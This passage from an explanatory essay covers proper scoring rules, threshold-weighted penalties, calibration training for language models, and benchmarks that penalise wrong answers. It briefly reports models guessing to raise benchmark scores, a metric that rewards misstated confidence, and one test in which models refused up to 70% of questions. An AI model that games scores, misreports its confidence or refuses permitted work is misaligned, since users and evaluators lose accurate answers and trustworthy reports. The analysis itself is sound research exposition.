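The clinic could also ask for two probabilities: that the drugs interact if the patient takes both, and that they interact if the patient doesn't. It would later score only the answer whose condition came true, with a weight of 10 for the first and 1 for the second. The assistant can minimise the two expected penalties separately, so it does best to report 0.2 and 0.8. The weight can depend on the facts because which answer is scored also depends on them. This doesn't fully answer Levinstein, because a conditional credence depends on two ordinary ones, and a more accurate credence in the condition can make the conditional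 credence less accurate. But for a patient who wants to know about taking the drugs together, 0.2 is the more useful figure.

### Grading only the disasters that happened

People often give weight to a forecast only after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, which killed 309 people. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites this case and the praise for economists who predicted the 2007–2008 financial crisis. If people judge forecasters only after a catastrophe, always predicting one becomes a worthwhile strategy.

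*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) illustrates the incentive to exaggerate with a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. Managers then ask whether the forecaster saw the rush coming, but nobody checks the forecast on ordinary days, so the forecaster can exaggerate without penalty. Checking forecasts only after something goes wrong is also unfair to honest forecasters. If the clinic's assistant gives each of 100 patients a 5% chance of a bad reaction and five of them have one, it is perfectly calibrated. Staff who review only those five cases will find a 5% forecast each time and conclude that the assistant was complacent.

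The algebra resembles the drug example, except that the weight now depends on the truth of the claim itself. Let a bad reaction have probability *p*, and let the Brier penalty count *k* times as much if the reaction happens. The best report is then

*kp*/(*kp* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.05, this is 0.34 for *k* = 10 and 0.91 for *k* = 200. If only the reactions that happened count, the best report is 1. (Levinstein notes that some proper scores do treat a claim's truth and falsity unequally, but they need a more complicated formula than a multiplied Brier score.)

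Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes to show how badly such grading can mislead. Each outcome had a predictable part and random noise, which made up two thirds of the variation. One forecaster knew the predictable part, a second knew only the overall distribution of outcomes, and a third knew the predictable part but always added 2.5 to it. The table gives their average scores, where lower is better.

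| Forecaster | Squared error, all outcomes | Squared error, largest 5% | Log score, all outcomes | Log score, largest 5% | Proper weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.164 |
| Knows only the overall distribution | 0.99 | 4.30 | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.204 |
| Always adds 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.205 |

The alarmist was by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the largest 5% of outcomes. This reversal happens only where prediction is difficult. When the noise was small enough, the forecaster that was best overall was also best on the extreme outcomes.

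The last column uses a score that emphasises extremes without rewarding exaggeration. When the outcome is extreme, the forecaster receives the usual logarithmic penalty for that outcome. Otherwise, the penalty depends on how much probability the forecaster gave to all non-extreme outcomes combined, so false alarms are penalised too. Another proper score that Lerch and colleagues tested adds up Brier scores for claims of the form "the outcome will be no higher than *z*", with larger weights for high values of *z*. This is again the weighted Brier score, with each weight fixed before the outcome. A clinic can do the same by giving the claim "this patient will have a severe reaction" a large weight and scoring it for every patient, including those who stay well. It can also safely examine the cases in which the assistant *stated* a high risk, because grouping cases by forecast, unlike grouping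 them by outcome, doesn't give alarmists an advantage.

Even proper weights may not help a grader find the better forecaster. Lerch and colleagues compared a correct forecast with one that gave the wrong probabilities to extreme outcomes, and tested how often each score detected the difference. When the weights concentrated on rare extremes, the ordinary logarithmic score detected it much more often than the weighted scores, because it used all the data. In most of their simulations, weighting didn't help. A clinic that wants to know which assistant has the better probabilities overall might therefore do best without weights, and use them only when it cares more about some claims than others.

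### Who sets the weights?

In the comparison of assistants A and B, anyone who knew the results could make either one win by choosing a weight below or above 2.5. The company selling A would have reason to call drug questions a minor part of the job. Fixing the weights before the truth is known keeps the assistant's reports honest, but a fair comparison also requires fixing them before anyone has seen how the systems perform. The same applies to researchers who weight the questions in a public benchmark.

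Whether the weights are epistemic or practical is harder to settle. Levinstein notes that Wikipedia has articles on quasars and medieval heresies, which hardly anyone needs for a decision, but would reject a well-researched history of one man's front lawn. The result of a coin toss matters a lot to someone who has bet on it but has little epistemic importance. Talbot leaves open whether what makes a claim interesting is purely epistemic. Even if some importance is purely epistemic, it is a poor guide in the clinic. A patient needs to know whether two common painkillers are safe together, even though how a drug binds to a receptor may be a more interesting question.

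The clinic could take its weights from the losses instead. The loss is 200 for a wrong answer about drugs and 5 for a wrong opening time, which suggests a weight of 40 for the drug claim. Correcting that claim would then be worth 0.80 × 40 = 32, still less than the 100 for the opening times. But neither of the repairs at the start of this section would change what the assistant does. At a credence of 0.9, it already gives the opening times and refers the drug question to staff, because it answers that question only above 0.995.

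If the assistant's credence in the false drug claim had been 0.999 and a repair lowered it to 0.99, the Brier penalty would fall by only 0.018, or 0.72 with the weight of 40. Yet the assistant would stop telling the patient that the drugs are safe and would refer the question to staff, which avoids a loss of 200. No weight on the drug claim can correct this mismatch, because the same weight applies to both the useful repair and the useless one. Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* connects the choice of scoring rule to the decisions a reasoner expects to face, so a designer can put the weight on the credences at which a decision changes.

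## How do scoring rules reflect the costs of decisions?

The Brier penalty changes whenever a credence changes, but the assistant's decision about the drugs changes only when its credence crosses 200/201 (about 0.995). A grader could therefore penalize bad decisions instead of distance from the truth. The two ways of grading are closely related. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) introduced a method of comparing forecasters that covers every proper scoring rule and every simple choice between two options.

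### One decision as a scoring rule

Suppose the assistant can either tell the patient that the drugs are safe together or refer the patient to staff. As before, a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −200 and a referral 0. If the drugs are safe, referring the patient loses the 1 that an answer would have gained. If they aren't, answering loses 200. Dividing each loss by their total, 201, gives 1/201 and 200/201.

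Any choice between acting on a claim and not acting on it can be put in this form, as long as acting is better if the claim is true and worse if it is false. After the division there is a number *t* between 0 and 1 such that the reasoner pays

- *t* for acting on a falsehood, and
- 1 − *t* for failing to act on a truth.

A reasoner with credence *p* expects to lose (1 − *p*)*t* by acting and *p*(1 − *t*) by not acting. Acting has the smaller expected loss when *p* > *t*, so *t* is also the threshold for acting. It is 200/201 for the drugs and 5/6, or about 0.83, for the opening time, the same values that *W*/(*R* + *W*) gives.

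These penalties form a scoring rule. If the assistant states a probability above *t*, it receives a penalty of *t* when the claim is false. If it states *t* or lower, it receives a penalty of 1 − *t* when the claim is true. The rule is proper because stating the actual credence always leads to the better choice. It isn't strictly proper, because 0.996 and 0.9999 lead to the same choice and get the same score. Under this rule, lowering the credence in the false drug claim from 0.999 to 0.99 removes the whole penalty, while lowering it from 0.9 to 0.1 changes nothing. The Brier score improves more with the second change.

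### Averaging over thresholds

A reasoner seldom knows every decision that will depend on a credence. If the worst likely reaction to the two drugs is a rash, a wrong answer might lose only 20, and the threshold would be 0.952. For a frail patient, a wrong answer might lose 2,000, and the threshold would be 0.9995. A grader can allow for this uncertainty by giving every threshold *t* a weight ω(*t*) and adding up the weighted charges.

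Let *x* be the stated probability. If the claim is true, the reasoner wrongly fails to act at every threshold from *x* upwards, so

penalty if true = ∫ from *x* to 1 of (1 − *t*) ω(*t*) d*t*

The integral sign ∫ stands for a sum over all thresholds in the range. If the claim is false, the reasoner wrongly acts at every threshold below *x*, so

penalty if false = ∫ from 0 to *x* of *t* ω(*t*) d*t*

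If every threshold has the same weight, ω = 2, the first integral is (1 − *x*)² and the second is *x*², which together are the Brier score. The weighting ω(*t*) = 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)) gives the logarithmic score instead. The factor 1 − *t* cancels in the first integral and leaves ∫ 1/*t* d*t* from *x* to 1, which is −ln *x*. The factor *t* cancels in the second and leaves −ln(1 − *x*).

The construction also explains why such scores are proper. Suppose a reasoner with credence *p* states a higher figure, *x*. Its decisions change only at thresholds between *p* and *x*, where it now acts although it would do better not to. At each of these thresholds the extra expected loss is (1 − *p*)*t* − *p*(1 − *t*), which equals *t* − *p*. Overstating therefore adds

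∫ from *p* to *x* of (*t* − *p*) ω(*t*) d*t*

to the expected penalty. This is never negative, and it is positive if every range of thresholds has some weight. With ω = 2 it comes to (*x* − *p*)², the same extra penalty as in the earlier proof for the Brier score. Understating works in the same way.

Conversely, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every continuous strictly proper score comes from some choice of weights. The absolute-difference score has no such weights. Its penalty falls at a steady rate as credence in a truth rises, which would require ω(*t*) = 1/(1 − *t*), and rises at the same rate as credence in a falsehood rises, which would require ω(*t*) = 1/*t*. These two formulas agree only at *t* = 1/2, so no collection of decisions would justify grading by absolute difference.

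Levinstein breaks ω(*t*) into two factors: how likely the reasoner is to face a decision with threshold *t*, and the average stake in such a decision. The stake is the total that the losses were divided by, which is 201 for the drugs and 6 for the opening time. The right play for a hand of blackjack is the same at a $1 table as at a $1,000 table, but a mistake costs a thousand times as much at the second.

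### The difference between 0.99 and 0.999

Choosing a proper scoring rule therefore means choosing which decisions matter. The table compares two increases in the credence given to a false claim.

| Change in credence | Brier score | Increase | Logarithmic score | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.25 to 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.69 to 0.92 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.9801 to 0.9980 | 0.018 | 4.61 to 6.91 | 2.30 |

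For the drug claim, only the second change affects what the assistant does. Yet the Brier score penalises the first change about six times as heavily as the second, while the logarithmic score penalises the second about ten times as heavily as the first. An importance weight on the drug claim can't correct the Brier score, but a different ω can, because it moves emphasis from one part of the scale to another. A grader can also combine both kinds of weighting by giving each claim its own ω, as Levinstein does. The function's overall height then sets how much the claim counts, and its shape sets which errors about the claim count most.

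The logarithmic score isn't an exact fit for high stakes either. In one of Levinstein's examples, a homeowner with credence 0.01 that the house will burn down next year should probably pay a good deal for insurance, and one with credence 0.0001 should not. Hardly any decision changes between one in a million and one in ten million, but the logarithmic penalty for a fire still rises by 2.30. For everyday decisions, extreme credences matter even less. The spherical score, a third common rule, gives a threshold of 0.5 nearly three times the weight of thresholds near 0 or 1. Levinstein thinks this is roughly right for rain, where the usual question is whether to take an umbrella.

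The choice of rule can also change which evidence is worth collecting. Levinstein imagines Alice, who has credence 0.5 that her team will win. She can either find out who is pitching, which will move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or make an inquiry that has a 20% chance of revealing the result and otherwise reveals nothing. Her expected Brier score is 0.1875 after the first and 0.2 after the second (lower is better), so by that rule she should look up the pitcher. Her expected logarithmic scores are about 0.56 and 0.55, which favour the second inquiry. A small chance of near-certainty is more useful to someone who will make decisions at extreme thresholds.

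### When missing a danger is worse than a false alarm

The Brier and logarithmic scores treat a claim and its negation symmetrically, so each gives the same penalty for a credence of 0.99 in a falsehood as for a credence of 0.01 in a truth. In the clinic, wrongly calling the drugs safe is far worse than making a needless referral, so a grader might want an asymmetric score.

The *beta family* of scores, which Buja and colleagues proposed in 2005, allows this. It uses the weights

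ω(*t*) = *t*^(α − 1) × (1 − *t*)^(β − 1)

Setting α = β = 0 gives the logarithmic score, and α = β = 1 gives half the Brier score. If α and β are both positive, the weight is centred on a threshold of α/(α + β), and increasing both in the same proportion concentrates the weight more tightly around that threshold. The penalty for being certain of a falsehood is then α/β times the penalty for being certain that a truth is false.

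Whether α or β should be larger depends on how the grader words the claim. If the claim is "these drugs are safe together", missing a danger means having a high credence in a falsehood, so α should exceed β. If the claim is "these drugs interact", the same mistake means having a low credence in a truth, so β should exceed α.

For the claim that the drugs are safe, α = 200 and β = 1 match the losses of 200 and 1. After rescaling so that the worst penalty is 1, the penalty for credence *x* in the claim is *x*^201 if the claim is false. The penalty rises sixfold, from about 0.13 to 0.82, as credence goes from 0.99 to 0.999, while the Brier score rises by less than 2%. If the claim is true, the penalty is at most 0.005 at any credence.

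But this rule hardly distinguishes between credences outside that range. At 0.95 the penalty for a false claim is only 0.00003. Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a Strictly Proper Scoring Rule*, call one such rule, with α = 30 and β = 90, "practically non-strict" because it would give almost the same score to someone who always says 0.85 as to someone who always says 0.5. An assistant trained on the clinic's version would get almost no reward for raising its credence from 0.5 to 0.9 when the drugs are safe, although it may have to learn to do that before it can learn finer distinctions.

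A gentler rule assumes that every threshold is equally likely and that a right answer is always worth 1. At a threshold of *t*, a wrong answer then loses *t*/(1 − *t*), so the total at stake is 1/(1 − *t*). Using this total as the weight (α = 1 and β = 0) gives a penalty of 1 − *x* if the claim is true and −ln(1 − *x*) − *x* if it is false. The penalty for a credence of 0.99 in a false claim is 3.6, and for 0.999 it is 5.9, while the penalty for a credence of 0.01 in a true claim is only 0.99. The score still changes whenever the credence does.

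The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster ranks best, although researchers have often found that it makes little difference among the popular rules. Merkle and Steyvers compared rules using ten people who had forecast the same 21 world events on a public website. The rankings under the Brier and logarithmic scores had a correlation of only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One person, who made extreme forecasts that were sometimes wrong, came third under the Brier score and last under the logarithmic score. The forecaster who came first under a third rule, with α = 9 and β = 3, came sixth under the Brier score. Ten people are too few to show how often such reversals happen, although a clinic choosing between two assistants would be comparing even fewer. The scores under the third rule were also so close together that small differences could reorder them.

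### Is accuracy only average usefulness?

So far the weights have been a tool for graders, but in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein also uses them to explain why accuracy matters. He assumes that all value is ultimately practical. A person who doesn't yet know which decisions she will face can still judge a credence by the loss she expects from relying on it, and this expected loss is a proper score. The account explains why measures of accuracy should be proper and how to choose among them, two questions that have troubled epistemic utility theory. They should be proper because averages of practical losses are proper, and the right measure for a person is the one that matches the decisions she expects.

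The account can't replace Joyce's argument for the probability rules, because Levinstein assumes from the start, on practical grounds, that the reasoner obeys them.

Critics can also object that accuracy then has no value of its own. Being right about whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand is worth nothing if no decision will ever depend on it, and few people would mind that result. But the same applies to the history of the early universe, which, as Levinstein himself points out in his paper on varying importance, nobody studies mainly for practical reasons. An astronomer who gets that history right seems to have achieved something even if nobody ever acts on it. A pragmatist can reply that such research sometimes proves useful, but then the astronomer's success has value only if the research does prove useful.

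In *When Propriety Is Improper*, Blackwell and Drucker (2017) give an account in which accuracy can matter for its own sake. They hold that people value believing truths much as they value money, and that a scoring rule describes how a particular person values true belief. The rule need not be proper. For example, someone might care about the absolute difference between their credence and the truth, which rewards rounding a high credence up to certainty. Blackwell and Drucker agree that this mismatch between credence and values is a problem, but say the person can fix it by changing either one. They don't think the mismatch alone shows that the values were inadmissible.

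A proper score can also be derived with nothing practical at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Gabrielle Kerbel, which builds on a suggestion by Horowitz. Suppose someone must guess either that a claim is true or that a biased coin with a known chance *t* of heads will land heads, and scores 1 for a true guess and 0 for a false one. They should guess the claim when their credence in it is above *t*. Averaging the expected score over all values of *t* equally gives half the Brier score with its sign reversed, plus an amount that doesn't depend on the credence. Giving some values of *t* more weight than others would produce a different proper score, and guessing provides no obvious reason to weight them equally, whereas practical decisions do provide a reason for choosing one set of weights over another.

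A clinic doesn't need to settle this dispute, since it wants its assistant's credences to be accurate for the sake of patients. It does need to identify the claim a decision depends on. Levinstein points out that someone who takes an umbrella in case of rain or snow is betting on "rain or snow", and that someone who doesn't mind drizzle is betting on heavier rain. Likewise, if staff would ignore a mild interaction between two drugs, the assistant's decision depends on whether the drugs interact *seriously*. Scoring the claim that they interact at all would grade the assistant on the wrong probability.

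### Training a model on averaged thresholds

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, turn this averaging into a training reward for language models. They start with a marking scheme that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. A model then gains by answering only if its chance of being right is above *t*.

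They first tried the obvious method of choosing the threshold *t* at random for each training question, telling the model its value and rewarding the model accordingly. But the trained model abstained about as often whatever the threshold. Even at *t* = 0, where a wrong answer has no penalty, it abstained so much that it often got fewer questions right than a model trained only for correctness.

In the method that worked, the model always answers and states a confidence *p*. A separate rule then withholds the answer if *p* is below the user's threshold, so the model never has to apply a threshold itself. For training, Wu and colleagues rescale the marks to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2*t* − 1 for abstaining, which leaves the threshold at *t*. They then average the reward over all thresholds. A model that states *p* counts as answering at every threshold below *p* and abstaining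 at every threshold above it. If all thresholds have equal weight, the average comes to 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one. With *y* equal to 1 or 0 as before, both cases fit

reward = *y* − (*p* − *y*)²

This is the same reward as RLCR's. The derivation shows that it treats all decision thresholds as equally important, partly because of the rescaling. In the original marks, the amount at stake grows with the threshold as 1/(1 − *t*). Averaging those marks directly would have produced the gentler asymmetric rule above, which has no upper limit on the penalty for a confident falsehood. Rescaling keeps the reward between −1 and 1, but it removes the extra emphasis on high thresholds that is needed for a question about drugs.

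A second version gives thresholds near 0 and 1 more weight, in proportion to 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), and leaves out the most extreme ones to keep the reward finite. The result resembles the logarithmic score, but unlike the logarithmic penalty that Damani and colleagues tried, it never makes a deliberately wrong answer more rewarding than an honest attempt. At any single threshold, the expected reward for an honest answer is at least as high when the answer is more likely to be right, so the same is true of the average. With thresholds below 0.01 and above 0.99 left out, for instance, an honest answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.03, compared with 0 for a deliberate mistake.

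Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They also tested a third source of confidence, the *critic*, a network that the training algorithm uses to predict an answer's reward. The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition-style problems. The calibration error is a form of ECE computed without sorting answers into bins.

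| Model | Right answers | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Reward for correctness only | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Averaged reward, equal weights | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Averaged reward, more weight near 0 and 1 | 36.4% | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
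| GPT-5, asked for its confidence | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

The averaged rewards greatly improved the model's stated confidence, and its accuracy was no lower than with a reward for correctness alone. The comparison between the two sets of weights is less informative because Wu and colleagues used a different training algorithm for the second set.

They emphasise that their small model beat GPT-5 at reducing wrong answers, by 0.806 to 0.207 on their own measure. They take the ratio of right to wrong answers, with both counts averaged over all thresholds, divide it by the ratio when the model always answers, and take the logarithm. Since an answer with confidence *p* is kept at a fraction *p* of the thresholds, the first ratio equals the total confidence in right answers divided by the total confidence in wrong ones. The measure isn't proper, because a model can improve its score by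 misstating its confidence. Suppose a model gives ten answers with a 0.9 chance of being right and ten with a 0.5 chance. If it states these figures honestly, the expected totals are 10.6 and 3.4, a ratio of about 3. If it states 0 for the second ten, the ratio rises to 9.

The small model's advantage doesn't depend on this measure, however. A model that was right 39.5% of the time and always gave 39.5% as its confidence would have a Brier score of 0.24, and the equal-weights model improved on that by a third. GPT-5's score was only about 4% better than the 0.22 it would have got by always giving its accuracy as its confidence. But GPT-5 had no training on this task and is no longer a leading model.

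The improvement carried over only partly to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The equal-weights model answered 5.8% of them correctly, and its calibration error was 0.46, down from 0.82 before training. That is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45 but much worse than Grok 4's 0.31, though Wu and colleagues describe it as on par with both. The model's Brier score was 0.34, whereas stating 6% confidence for every answer would have earned a better score of about 0.055. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well (AUROC 0.70) but was still far too high. The critic did worse, with a calibration error of 0.67.

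Wu and colleagues also trained versions that attach a confidence to each step of the final solution, although the training data marked only final answers as right or wrong. One version multiplied the step confidences to get a confidence for the answer, and another took the lowest. Multiplying can hide overconfidence in the steps. Ten steps at 0.8 give 0.11, which is reasonable for a wrong answer even if 0.8 is too high for every step. When the lowest is used, the answer gets 0.11 only if at least one step does. With GPT-5 judging which steps were correct, the version that took the lowest separated sound steps from faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for multiplication and 0.62 before training. Its calibration error for steps was still 0.26.

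None of these tests comes close to the threshold for the clinic's drug question. If all thresholds are weighted equally, those above 0.995 get only half a percent of the total weight. Even if a model had 0.995 confidence in each of its answers to the 100 BeyondAIME problems and was perfectly calibrated, it would make half an error on average, so 100 problems are far too few to distinguish it from a model that is right 99% of the time.

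## How should tests of language models penalise wrong answers?

Most popular tests of language models ask for an answer without a probability. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this marking scheme is one reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence.

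If a test gives points only for right answers, as some training rewards do, a guess with a chance *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*. Abstaining scores 0, so guessing never has a lower expected score. Someone who has no idea when Adam Kalai's birthday is can name any date and expect about 1/365 of a point. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

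Suppose two versions of the clinic's assistant both answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 4 right. The version that guesses has the higher accuracy, 64% to 60%, although it has given patients 36 wrong answers.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article with the same title as the preprint, gives a real case from the SimpleQA questions. The last two columns of the table show what each model would have scored if wrong answers had lost points.

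| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the other model, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer puts the other model ahead. But a program that always abstained would score 0 in all three columns, and would beat both models if each wrong answer lost a whole point.

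The argument describes the strategy that maximises a model's score. It explains how real models behave only if developers train or select models for their scores on such tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model marks answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer that contains a falsehood. So there is pressure to build models that guess, but developers can resist it. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini after o4-mini, even though the newer model was slightly less accurate on the SimpleQA test.

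Marking is only one cause of false statements. The preprint also proves that a model trained to imitate text will make errors about facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, such a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The preprint offers marking as the reason later training doesn't teach the model to abstain on those questions.

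### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose an *open rubric*, in which the question itself states how the grader will mark it. The instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer gets 1 point, "I don't know" gets 0, and a wrong answer loses

*t*/(1 − *t*)

This is the formula for the belief threshold, solved for the penalty. The penalty is 1 for *t* = 0.5, 3 for *t* = 0.75 and 9 for *t* = 0.9. The preprint gives 2 for *t* = 0.75, but that penalty corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. At *t* = 0 there is no penalty, as in ordinary marking. Some school examinations, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long penalised wrong answers.

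One version of the prompts in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) has no negative marks: a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*. Answering is again worthwhile only when *p* > *t*. At any single threshold, this version ranks models identically to the version with penalties, because subtracting *t* from every mark and dividing by 1 − *t* converts the first into the second. The rankings can differ when a grader averages over several thresholds, because the version with penalties gives high thresholds more influence, as do the marks that Wu and colleagues started from.

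A test should tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is secret, a model that answers whenever it is more than 50% confident will tend to outscore a more cautious model when a wrong answer loses 1 point, but score below it when a wrong answer loses 9. If the penalty is stated, a single model can do best in both cases. A model with this ability, which Kalai and colleagues call *behavioural calibration*, abstains exactly when its chance of being right is below the stated threshold. (The preprint's definition mistakenly reverses the inequality.) A grader can check for behavioural calibration by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

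The version *Nature* published in 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds an experiment with four leading models. According to *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, which describes the code, the researchers gave each model all 4,326 SimpleQA questions under different instructions about abstaining. Whether models follow such instructions is a separate question from whether the marking rewards them for it.

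### Objections to a stated penalty

People often want a guess. A programmer looking for a bug would rather have a suggestion with a 30% chance of being right than none, because checking it takes only a minute. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude models for false statements, the models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, and OpenAI judged that this limited their usefulness. Under the open rubric, a user who wants guesses can set *t* to 0.

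But users rarely state a threshold, so a model's score under stated thresholds doesn't show how it behaves without one. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) measures that behaviour. It tests systems that look up documents before answering, and deducts 4 points for each wrong answer without disclosing the penalty. The evaluator has therefore chosen the threshold, 0.8, and a product designed for people who want guesses will score badly even if it follows its instructions. A clinic choosing an assistant needs a test with an undisclosed penalty if its patients will ask questions without giving a threshold, and a test with a stated threshold if its developers will put one in the instructions.

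Another objection is that three outcomes are too few. "Some time in autumn" is a true and useful answer about Kalai's birthday, but the rubric has no mark for it. When *t* is 0.75, the rubric also treats answers held with 0.76 and 0.99 confidence alike. Asking for a probability and applying a proper scoring rule would distinguish between them. Kalai and colleagues accept that their categories are crude, but point out that stated probabilities can sound absurd, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th".

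Penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and in 57% of its virology questions. Suppose the key marks the right answer as wrong in each of these questions. A model that knew everything would get about 93.5% of its answers marked right. At *t* = 0.95, where a wrong answer loses 19 points, its expected score would be 0.935 − 0.065 × 19 = −0.30 per question, and it would do best to abstain on the whole test. Under ordinary marking, the same errors would lower every score only slightly. A benchmark therefore needs a much more accurate answer key before it can use high thresholds.

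For the clinic, the most important objection is that one penalty can't suit both questions about opening times and questions about drugs. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm, but call this impractical because harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They would accept thresholds that are somewhat arbitrary, or even random, as long as the instructions state them.

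### Do leaderboards penalise errors?

At least one test, AA-Omniscience, penalises wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced it in November 2025. Its index adds a point for a right answer, subtracts a point for a wrong one and gives nothing for abstaining, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. SimpleQA had already separated wrong answers from questions not attempted, as *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) explains, but ranking models by the share of right answers ignores that distinction.

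Both are specialised tests of factual knowledge. Kalai and colleagues think that adding more such tests won't be enough while the main ones reward guessing, because a developer loses more by abstaining on nine benchmarks than it gains by abstaining on a tenth. They want stated thresholds in established tests such as SWE-bench, which grades software repairs by running the program's own tests. A single penalty of 1 also suits few real uses. For example, it would reward the clinic's assistant for telling a patient that two drugs are safe together when its credence is only 0.6.

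### Pricing each error separately

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate penalty, *L*, for a wrong answer to each of its 15,000 questions, an approach that Kalai and colleagues considered impractical. Half the questions can be answered, and come from 17 existing datasets on subjects such as medicine, law and programming. The other half, taken from AbstentionBench, should be refused because they lack information or rest on a false premise. AbstentionBench contains 20 datasets, according to Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench*.

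A right answer scores 1, and so does refusing a question that has no answer. A wrong answer scores −*L*. Refusing a question that the model could have answered scores −*C*, because the user must then look for help elsewhere. If the question has an answer and the model's chance of being right is *p*, it expects *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* from answering and −*C* from refusing. It should answer when

*p* ≥ (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*)

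When *C* = 0, this is the familiar threshold *L*/(1 + *L*). Lei and colleagues use *C* = 2 for their main results. The table applies the rule to two of their questions, the highest penalty in the benchmark, and the clinic's question about drugs.

| Question | *L* | Threshold, *C* = 0 | Threshold, *C* = 2 | Threshold, *C* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What two drinks in a given text have in common | 1.07 | 0.52 | always answer | always answer |
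| When evidence counts as hearsay | 4.77 | 0.83 | 0.48 | always answer |
| The question with the highest price | 104.7 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Whether two drugs are safe together (the clinic) | 200 | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.915 |

Here "always answer" includes giving answers the model knows are false, because a wrong answer about the drinks loses 1.07 and a needless refusal loses 2. At *C* = 2, the same is true of every answerable question with a wrong-answer penalty below 2, and half of all the penalties in the benchmark are below 2.

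The rule also assumes the model knows that the question has an answer. Let *a* be its credence that it does. Refusing is then worth (1 − *a*) − *aC*, and the model should answer when

*p* ≥ 1 − *a*(1 + *C*)/(1 + *L*)

One question asks for the best treatment for a woman whose hands tremble, but leaves out the diagnosis. The penalty for a wrong answer is 14.56. A model that is certain the question has an answer should give one only if *p*, the probability that its answer is right, is at least 0.81. A model that is only 80% sure the question has an answer needs *p* to be at least 0.85. It should refuse however well it knows the textbook, because *p* can't exceed the 80% chance that the question has an answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, answered "Propranolol", while Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash refused.

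Lei and colleagues treat *C* as the value of one more unit of a limited resource. Suppose the clinic's staff can take two referrals this morning, and the assistant has three doubtful questions, with expected scores of −9.05, −3 and −0.5 if it answers them. It should refer the first two and answer the third. Being able to refer the third as well would save 0.5, so *C* is 0.5. If staff have time for every referral, an extra place adds nothing and *C* is 0.

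Lei and colleagues used language models' judgments to set *L*, the penalty for a wrong answer, for each question. The models saw questions in groups of four and picked the one where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least, assuming that an ordinary adult relies on the answer. There were 18,750 groups. At least two models judged each group, and others joined in when those two disagreed. The researchers then used a statistical method called a Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into one number per question. They set the median penalty at 2, partly because psychologists have found that people give losses about twice the weight of equal gains. The penalties range from 0.07 to 104.7, with a mean of 5.1.

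### What UtilityBench found

Lei and colleagues tested 20 models with extended reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. In each prompt, they told the model to say "I cannot answer" unless it had enough information and was confident. To calculate their measure, UtilityAUC, they rank a model's responses by a score, keep the top ones and replace the rest with refusals. They average the resulting utility over every possible cut-off, then rescale the average so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 the best. In the main comparison, the score is 1 for an answer and 0 for a refusal.

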